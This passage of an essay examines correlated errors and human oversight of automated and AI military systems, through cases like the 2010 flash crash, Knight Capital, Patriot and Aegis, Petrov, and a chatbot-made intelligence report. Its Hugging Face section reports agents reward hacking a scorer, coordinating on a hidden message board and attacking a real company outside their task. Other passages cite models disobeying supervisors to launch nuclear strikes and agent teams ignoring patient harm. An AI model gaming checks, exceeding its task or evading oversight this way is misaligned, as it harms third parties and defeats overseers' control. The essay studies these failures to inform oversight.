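If all 100 operators instead use the same model and accept whatever it recommends, and the model is wrong 1% of the time, the expected number of errors is still one. But there is now a 1% chance that all 100 err together and a 99% chance that none does.

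This is the danger of a common-mode error, and a good record can hide it. The independent operators make at least one mistake on 63% of occasions, so their commander regularly sees mistakes and learns to expect them. But a commander who watches the shared model on 50 occasions has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Let n be the number of operators, p the chance that each one errs, and ρ the correlation between any two operators' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the operators always err together. Each operator adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of operators adds ρp(1 − p). Together they give

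variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For 100 operators with a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors is one whatever the correlation, but the spread around it changes a great deal:

| Correlation (ρ) | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 99 | 9.9 |

A correlation of 0.1 makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be for independent operators. In a force of 1,000, the variance would be about 101 times as large, because the formula multiplies the correlation by the number of other operators. Adding people who rely on the same software therefore averages out mistakes much less than adding people who don't.

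Human errors aren't independent either. The Army had trained its Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the same system and react the same way. Errors also aren't perfectly correlated among users of the same model, because they see different roads in different weather, and a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. An army would have to measure the correlation for its own systems, and peacetime tests may miss the conditions that trigger a shared mistake. An enemy might also trigger one deliberately, for example by painting every tank in a pattern that makes the model classify it as an ambulance.

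### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have some of the best records of fast automated errors, because regulators can reconstruct them second by second. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index suddenly dropped by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. The two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of their findings.

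Markets were already nervous that day about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The company had made a sale of this size once before, using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, but this time the algorithm finished in 20 minutes.

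The company presumably wanted to sell without driving the price down sharply. Its algorithm used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, which was reasonable on most days because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. The proxy failed partly because the algorithm's own sales helped raise the volume. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The algorithm responded to the rising volume by selling faster.

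A little algebra shows how a modest 9% can run away. Let B be the other traders' ordinary volume per minute, and let each contract the algorithm sells change hands k more times. If the total volume V settles at a steady level, it equals B + 0.09V × (1 + k), so

V = B / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

With no resales, the total is about 10% above ordinary volume. With five resales per contract, it is more than twice ordinary volume, and with ten it is 100 times ordinary volume. With 11, no steady level exists and the volume keeps growing until something stops it. Real traders don't resell a fixed number of times, but the example shows why nobody could have judged the 9% rule safe without knowing how other people's software would respond to it.

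The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers came back, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause had interrupted the feedback even though nobody had fixed the selling algorithm's rule, and the algorithm kept running until about 2:51.

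Other automatic pauses that afternoon made matters worse. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop if prices moved too far. When these systems stopped at about the same time, a significant number of firms withdrew from the market, and some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had been minutes earlier, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution by itself, but the pauses were also a common-mode response, in which many systems react to the same event in the same way.

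Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, stressed that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), but the selling algorithm is a clear case of goal misspecification because it did exactly what it was instructed to do. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled all of the most extreme trades, a remedy that no army has.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a botched software installation led to a loss that nearly ruined Knight Capital, an American broker. The case shows in unusual detail how each part of the correction delay can go wrong, though it did not involve a misspecified goal.

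In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, which still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a setting that activated this old code. It was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares, and nobody had tested the old code since. As a result, the server could not detect when an order was complete.

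On 1 August, while processing 212 customer orders, the faulty code produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 for each order. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the system ran.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw huge holdings pile up in one account. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the holdings came from.

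Knight had not decided in advance when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so it left this one running while technicians searched for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused incoming orders to activate the old code there too.

Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop any trades. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at that point could have kept the losses small. The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

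A military staff could plausibly repeat most of Knight's mistakes, including leaving warnings unread and trying to repair the system while it was running. It could not easily produce as many wrong actions, because an air force has a limited stock of missiles and needs people to load them, while a server can send another million orders at almost no cost. But Knight's staff still took three-quarters of an hour to stop the system, even though they could see that something was badly wrong and losses of $10 million a minute gave them every incentive to act.

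### When two fast systems face each other

In the flash crash, two kinds of software with different owners reacted to each other. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that opposing armies could create the same kind of loop. An army whose machines react faster pressures its rivals to automate too, even if they would rather keep people in charge. If the rivals automate, every side may end up with less control over the fighting and no lasting advantage. Scharre quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

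In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which automated forces escalate so fast that people struggle to control them.

In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring countries each put an automatic battery on their border. Each battery fires back 1.5 shots for every shot it detects. A sensor then mistakes a clap of thunder for a single shot. The tenth volley is about 58 shots. If each volley takes 30 seconds, the exchange reaches that point in five minutes. If an officer had to approve each volley and took an hour to do so, the two governments would have ten hours to telephone each other.

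Both batteries' settings determine whether the exchange grows. If the second battery fired only 0.6 shots for each one it detected, every round trip would multiply the fire by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the shooting would die out. But neither country knows the other's setting, so neither can find out whether the pair is stable by testing only its own battery. Scharre similarly says in the interview that a military's systems may do well in its own tests, but that the military does not know how they will interact with the enemy's.

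The Chicago exchange could stop everyone's E-Mini trading at once, and regulators can require such pauses, but no authority can impose one on two countries at war. Scharre says there is no good way to "call timeout", and any pause would have to come from an agreement between the states.

Weapons are much slower than trades. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, and a battery that has fired all its missiles has to wait for a crew to reload it. These limits would slow most exchanges of fire and restrict the size of many. They offer less protection against cyberattacks or between forces at close range. Forty minutes is also a short time if nobody has decided who can call a halt, as Knight found. And a missile may be impossible to recall after launch, however long its flight.

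States can also hold fire. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Radar operators saw nothing. Although Petrov later put the odds that the warning was genuine at 50/50, he told his superiors that it was a malfunction, which kept the error from spreading.

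Scharre accepts much of this. In the interview, he says that combat at superhuman speed might take several decades to arrive, that militaries can choose how to use automation, and that many American officers want people to stay in control. Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s, but navies have rarely used their automatic modes in combat. Petrov, however, could hold fire only because the Soviet Union had left the judgement to a person. A government that wants its automated forces to show the same restraint has to specify it in software, and military aims have always been hard to specify that way. Scharre's example is the instruction "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war". A ship's captain can make sense of this vague instruction, but Scharre doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

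Newer models may interpret such orders better, but they may not obey them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

No flash war has ever happened, so the argument rests on an analogy and on reasoning about incentives. It is most convincing for missile defence, cyber operations and fights between drones, where a side that waits for human approval may lose before the approval comes. It is much less convincing for a decision to bomb another country's capital, because political leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves and an extra hour's delay would rarely lose them a war.

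### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Errors can also become more correlated while a system is running, if its parts influence one another. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed.

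An agent with an impossible task set up a message board that other agents could find, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing answers mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had none. This is reward hacking on a large scale. The agents believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify any that had cheated. Hundreds of them attacked a real company largely to get around this check, which, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not included in its version of the test.

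Only a small share of the agents joined the message board, at most 6% if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their "peers". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one agent that cited what its peers were doing as a reason to continue.

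Contact between the agents probably made their behaviour more alike, though METR's figures cannot prove it. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for a way to cheat, so the ones that found the board may have been more willing than most to join an attack. Most of the activity also came from one unreleased OpenAI model, which the company calls "highly persistent".

Correcting the error took a long time relative to the agents' speed. They began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In terms of the formula, the developer failed at the noticing stage, and Hugging Face had to stop the attack itself.

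METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, limited their investigation to a period that OpenAI had defined, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

A missile with a short list of permitted actions could not behave like this, so the incident is poor evidence about most weapons now in service. It is more relevant to the agents that the Pentagon wants for planning and battle management, which may run on similar models. It is also relevant to future drone swarms, which Scharre expects to be networked and to adapt together without human direction. Drones in such a swarm would share information by design, so an error about what counts as a target could spread among them without a secret message board.

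### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Even when agents are allowed to work together, an error can go uncorrected because each agent leaves it to the others. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

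One of their tasks was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even software that treated those 27 and no one else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so it was impossible to meet both goals, and the agents had to decide how to weigh lives against money.

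Srinivasan and colleagues gave this task to single agents and to teams of nine. In each team, a manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder, and all nine agents ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's software, a difference of roughly 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the two least capable ones. On a different task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. A good result from one agent, or from one team on one task, is weak evidence about how the next team will behave.

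Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole, so they often never saw the patients it missed. When they did see harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. In effect, dividing the work made agents slower to notice errors and slower to decide to act. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that ignores its limits can also do damage.

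A kill chain divides work in a similar way, and each program in it can meet its own specification while none checks whether a building is now a school. But the sepsis task is very different from a targeting system. Its agents wrote code rather than choosing targets, and the researchers deliberately built in the conflict between safety and cost. They also compared the teams' choices with a single agent's, which were not necessarily right.

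Neither a group chat nor having the agents review one another's modules reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what the whole system had to do to be safe, and for one coder to be responsible for checking that it did, with the authority to change any other coder's work.

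## Why human approval misses errors

In the sepsis experiment, teams did better once one agent had to check the finished software. In a kill chain, the officer who approves each target usually has that duty, but has limited time.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets a day. Reviewing each one for an hour would require about 42 people working at any given time, day and night. One Israeli officer spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. At that rate, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours. Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have just under five minutes per target.

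All three headquarters can truthfully report that a person approved every strike. They differ in how many wrong targets get past the reviewers:

wrong targets approved = targets × machine error share × (1 − share caught)

If 5% of the 1,000 targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors approve five wrong targets a day, while those who catch 10% approve 45.

To catch an error, reviewers need time to examine the target properly, information that would look different if the machine were wrong, and the freedom to refuse. A review fails if any of these is missing, so their effects roughly multiply. Suppose reviewers have time to examine 80% of the targets properly, their evidence would expose half of the errors, and they act on 70% of their doubts. They would catch 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28% of the errors. Hiring enough staff to examine every target properly would raise that only to 35%.

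Lavender's reviewers mostly lacked information, while the users who ignored the warnings about Minab had it and went ahead anyway.

Catching a high share of errors does not prove that a review is good, because an officer who rejects every target catches every error. A missile-defence crew that rejected every target would let every real missile through.

### Trust, attention and skill

Reviewers with time and information still miss errors, partly because of automation bias. They also lose concentration, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

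*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested automation bias in students flying a simulated aircraft. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automatic aid that usually alerted them correctly when something needed attention. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

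*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes experiments closer to targeting. Volunteers controlling a simulated armed drone saw a quick series of pictures marked as allies or enemies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, volunteers reversed their decision in more than half of the cases in one experiment and about two-thirds in another. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but the random advice lowered their accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing.

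More knowledge of AI does not steadily reduce automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with help from an AI tool or a human analyst. They varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also affected how people used the advice.

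This matters for a military that wants to put AI models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", according to the memo announcing Hegseth's AI strategy, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Many of those people will soon know a little about AI. But Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public, not military officers who work on targeting, and they did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so the study cannot show what effect a training course would have.

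An observer who distrusts the machine can still miss an error. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. In his famous experiment, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, according to *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948).

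Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that much of this effect disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer. This supports adding an undo button wherever the action can still be reversed.

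Better software can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong targets from 5% to 2%, and because reviewers now rarely see an error, they catch 40% of them instead of 80%. They will then approve 12 wrong targets out of every 1,000, up from 10. These catch rates are invented, and the upgrade would still help if reviewers kept catching more than half of the errors. An army has to measure the catch rate again after each upgrade, because the old figure may no longer hold.

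Loss of skill takes longer to appear. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain the drop. Still, a targeting analyst who only sees drone footage with the software's outlines already drawn on it could plausibly lose the ability to read footage without them.

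Just Security also treats de-skilling and automation bias as separate threats to human control, and adds confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The distinction matters because teaching analysts about the machine's faults might make them more sceptical, but it would not help those who are exhausted or who never learned to do the job without the machine.

### What Hawley found in Patriot's crews

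Patriot's crews were soldiers firing real weapons, unlike the participants in those experiments. Hawley led the Army's internal work on the crews' vigilance after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003.

It began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas. Vane asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time and described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks nobody can reliably do that job. Automation had turned operators from controllers into monitors, who had less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. When something unusual happened, they had to work out what was going on before they could decide whether to intervene.

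*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT by Bertuccelli (2004), shows how little time the officer had for checks during an engagement. The radar took about 20 seconds to detect a launch, and preparing an interceptor took another 20. In between, the officer had 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the likely point of impact and the target's identity.

Hawley blames the Army for much of the crews' trust in Patriot. The system's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less, on the common assumption that a more automated system needs less human expertise. Hawley argues that such a system often needs more, because operators have to understand how the software reaches its conclusions to know when it might be wrong.

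The training was also poorly designed. Crews practised "rote drills" and qualified by completing procedures correctly. This left them as brittle, in Hawley's word, as the software: they handled familiar situations well and unusual ones badly. Routine transfers moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

American air-defence systems officially had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined this requirement. Developers and commanders could satisfy it with "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

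Hawley has a personal stake in this account because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the account does not rest only on hindsight, since a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the 2003 war.

The Army's board of inquiry into the F/A-18's loss, however, recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters, who it thought had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Both views might be right about the evidence, since an officer with seconds to decide can easily miss a clue that is obvious to a board with months to study it.

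After 2003 the Army added oversight to the decision to fire and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made training much longer, and similar incidents still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

Hawley nevertheless supports automatic fire against a mass ballistic missile attack, when people who insist on checking everything would be overwhelmed. Too little trust in automation is also dangerous. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to give that approval, and Hawley says it was lucky that no more came.

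### How the Navy ran Aegis

The Navy's Aegis does a similar job from ships, tracking aircraft and missiles by radar and guiding the missiles that shoot them down. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two systems and argues that an organisation's doctrine and training affect automation bias, even when the technology and the task are alike.

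One difference is that an Aegis crew can adjust what the computer does more finely than a Patriot crew can. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it was nearly all or nothing and gave operators few ways to influence an engagement once the mode was on. An Aegis crew can set rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, for how the computer should treat a particular kind of track. For example, the crew might let the computer fire by itself at low, fast objects from one direction and leave everything else to people. Sailors who have worked through those rules are more likely to know what the computer will do next. The officer who ordered Patriot's launchers to "ready" apparently did not know what the system would do.

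People in firm control can also make errors that the machine did not. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The Navy then funded years of research into how crews make decisions under stress.

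The comparison suggests that the Navy's methods are safer, but it cannot prove it. Patriot batteries in 2003 had an unusually large number of friendly aircraft flying past them. And in 2024 the captain of USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, fired on two American jets.

### The Chinese ship

The false report that circulated about a Chinese ship during the Iran war shows how an error can get past people even when they don't have to decide within a minute. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and said it happened in the spring.

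According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was part of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

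Two of CNN's four sources described the preparations to board the ship, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the episode "almost started a war". Officials stopped the operation only after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions.

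It is still unclear what prompted anyone to recheck the report. The Jerusalem Post says a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated it, but also says the same analyst used the chatbot, so the newspaper may have garbled CNN's account. No one has published the chatbot's name, the analyst's question or how many hours passed between the report and the correction.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are likely to question a rough note saying "the chatbot thinks this is nuclear equipment", but a report in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has already asked those questions. Suppose three officers read a false report in turn, and each has an independent 50% chance of spotting the error. It will get past all three one time in eight. But if the text contains no clue that it is wrong and nobody opens the sources, the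 error will get past all three every time, and extra signatures will only add delay.

Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be correct, but the published facts do not establish it. The analyst could have trusted the chatbot over contrary evidence, had no contrary evidence, or been in a hurry.

Human review worked in the end because someone went back and checked the original intelligence. Officials could still change their minds with aircraft in the air, because a cargo ship covers perhaps 30 kilometres in an hour and the plan was to board it. They could not have done so after firing a missile at a building. They were also lucky that someone checked, because they had no common procedure to rely on. CNN reports that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and safety procedures, and have no single standard for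 verifying what AI produces.

### What allowed Petrov to doubt

People who argue for keeping a human in the loop often have Stanislav Petrov in mind, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged that a warning of five American missiles was false. He had much less time than the officials who stopped the boarding, because a missile would take about half an hour to arrive. But he had other advantages over the readers of the report on the Chinese ship.

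Petrov, a trained engineer, knew the warning came from a new machine. The system rated the warning as highly reliable, but five missiles did not fit the attack he expected. A secret nuclear shipment, by contrast, fitted what many American officers might have expected during a war with Iran.

He could also ask radar operators, who were not using the same satellites. Their empty screens were weak evidence at first, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, but they became stronger evidence with each minute. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was not sure he had been right until 23 minutes after he reported a malfunction, when nothing had happened. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

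Petrov's freedom to refuse was less secure. His instructions were to pass warnings on, and he told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He believed that one of them might have reported an attack. The army later reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly during the alarm. An armed force that relies on officers like Petrov needs people to break its rules at the right moment, and it cannot tell in advance who will.

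Petrov also had only one alarm to think about. An officer who gets 1,000 recommendations a day can't spend 23 minutes on each, because that would take 383 hours. Petrov thought the odds were even, so his decision is poor evidence that people will usually get such cases right.

### The hearing in September 2026

On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The article concludes that the growing problem is whether the person who decides has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice, according to Lenta.ru's Russian summary, *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026).

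No opponents of that view testified at the hearing. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the armed forces or a company that sells targeting software.

The military usually answers that people still decide. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) panel on the Iran war, the moderator noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, had confirmed the use of AI but said that humans make the final decisions on strikes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who later testified at the hearing, told the same panel that AI targeting in this war was unique in its scale. Humans may make the final decisions, but if Feldstein is right about the scale, the review-time calculation shows why that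 offers little reassurance.

At a Senate hearing, a defence official named Marks gave a different answer, telling Senator Mark Kelly that any system the Pentagon buys, and any commander who uses it, must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly, whose office published the exchange, replied that this law might not be clear about such systems. Even where the law is clear, a duty to comply doesn't give reviewers more time to check each target.

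After the Minab strike, Palantir upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to Keating. This could reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer, but nobody has published a measurement of its effect.

There is also a serious case for accepting less human review. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American advocacy group that wants policymakers to pay urgent attention to autonomous targeting, concedes that AI can process more information, faster, than any human team. A quick machine recommendation with a brief human check may be better for a commander than a slow human assessment that arrives after the missile has landed. This argument is strong when a ship is under missile attack, but weak when the target is a school-sized building that has stood in the same place for years.

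American rules focus mainly on who fires a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends targets. They think policymakers have neglected such software in the mistaken belief that it preserves human judgement, even though its recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

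The Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) quotes this phrase and argues that human authority cannot come down to "who clicks last". Read literally, the "or" means that a 20-second approval might be enough. The bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would give reviewers some of the independent information they need, but only if the source is up to date. Checking the military's own database, for example, would have confirmed the mistake at Minab.

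## Correcting a machine compared with correcting a person

A reviewer who catches a wrong target prevents one wrong strike, but preventing the next one requires correcting the person or machine that picked the target. Critics of military AI often argue that this is harder with a machine, because machines fail in ways nobody can predict. When the UN's disarmament research institute announced his report *Known Unknowns*, Arthur Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" (UNIDIR, 2021).

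To correct an error, people have to notice it, find its cause, change the behaviour, and check that the change worked and did no other damage. Suppose an army keeps bombing water tankers because it believes they carry enemy fuel. The mistake could come from an officer, a rule an engineer wrote, or a model trained on labelled images.

| Step | An officer | A written rule | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
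| Notice the error | The officer may have doubts, or a colleague may | Someone has to compare the results with the aim | The same, but the errors may fit no familiar pattern |
| Find the cause | Ask the officer, who may not know | Read the code and replay the log | Replay the log with changed inputs and see what alters the output |
| Change the behaviour | Explain, then tell every other officer | Edit the rule and send it to every drone | Retrain the model, restore an older version or restrict its use |
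| Check the change | Watch the officer for a while | Rerun old cases and test what the edit affects | Rerun old cases and test widely, because other behaviour may have shifted |

The written rule is usually the easiest of the three to correct, so the critics' claim can't be true of machines in general. It is more plausible for trained models, mainly when people try to find the cause of an error and check the repair.

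People can doubt an order before anyone else has noticed a problem with it. An officer told to attack every heavy vehicle on a road would probably stop at a convoy of ambulances and call headquarters. A system that follows a written rule won't stop to check unless an engineer has programmed it to. A language model can also question an odd instruction, but it may identify the intended goal and still not pursue it, as METR found with o3.

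Noticing an error also requires contact with the weapon. ARI points out that armies most want autonomy where communications fail, which is also where a model's mistakes are most dangerous. A drone that has lost its radio link can't report what it has hit, and nobody can send it new orders. Sometimes the radio silence is deliberate. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that a commander might value surprise more than the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

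### Finding the cause

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes two things people want from military AI. It should be predictable, meaning it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning it does so for intelligible reasons. Once someone notices that a model attacks every water tanker, its behavior is predictable, and a commander can keep it away from roads that tankers use without knowing why it attacks them. Engineers need to know why in order to repair the model. If it was responding to the tankers' long shadows, adding pictures of tankers taken at noon, when shadows are short, may not stop the attacks.

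In 2016, UNIDIR wrote that even the operators of a trained network did not fully understand the logic it had learned, that nobody could formally prove how it would behave, and that the methods for interpreting it were crude.

Methods for tracing how a model reaches its answers have improved a lot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while others worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one instead. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer methods may do better, but an accident investigator needs an explanation of one particular error and cannot yet count on getting it.

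People also give false explanations in good faith. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

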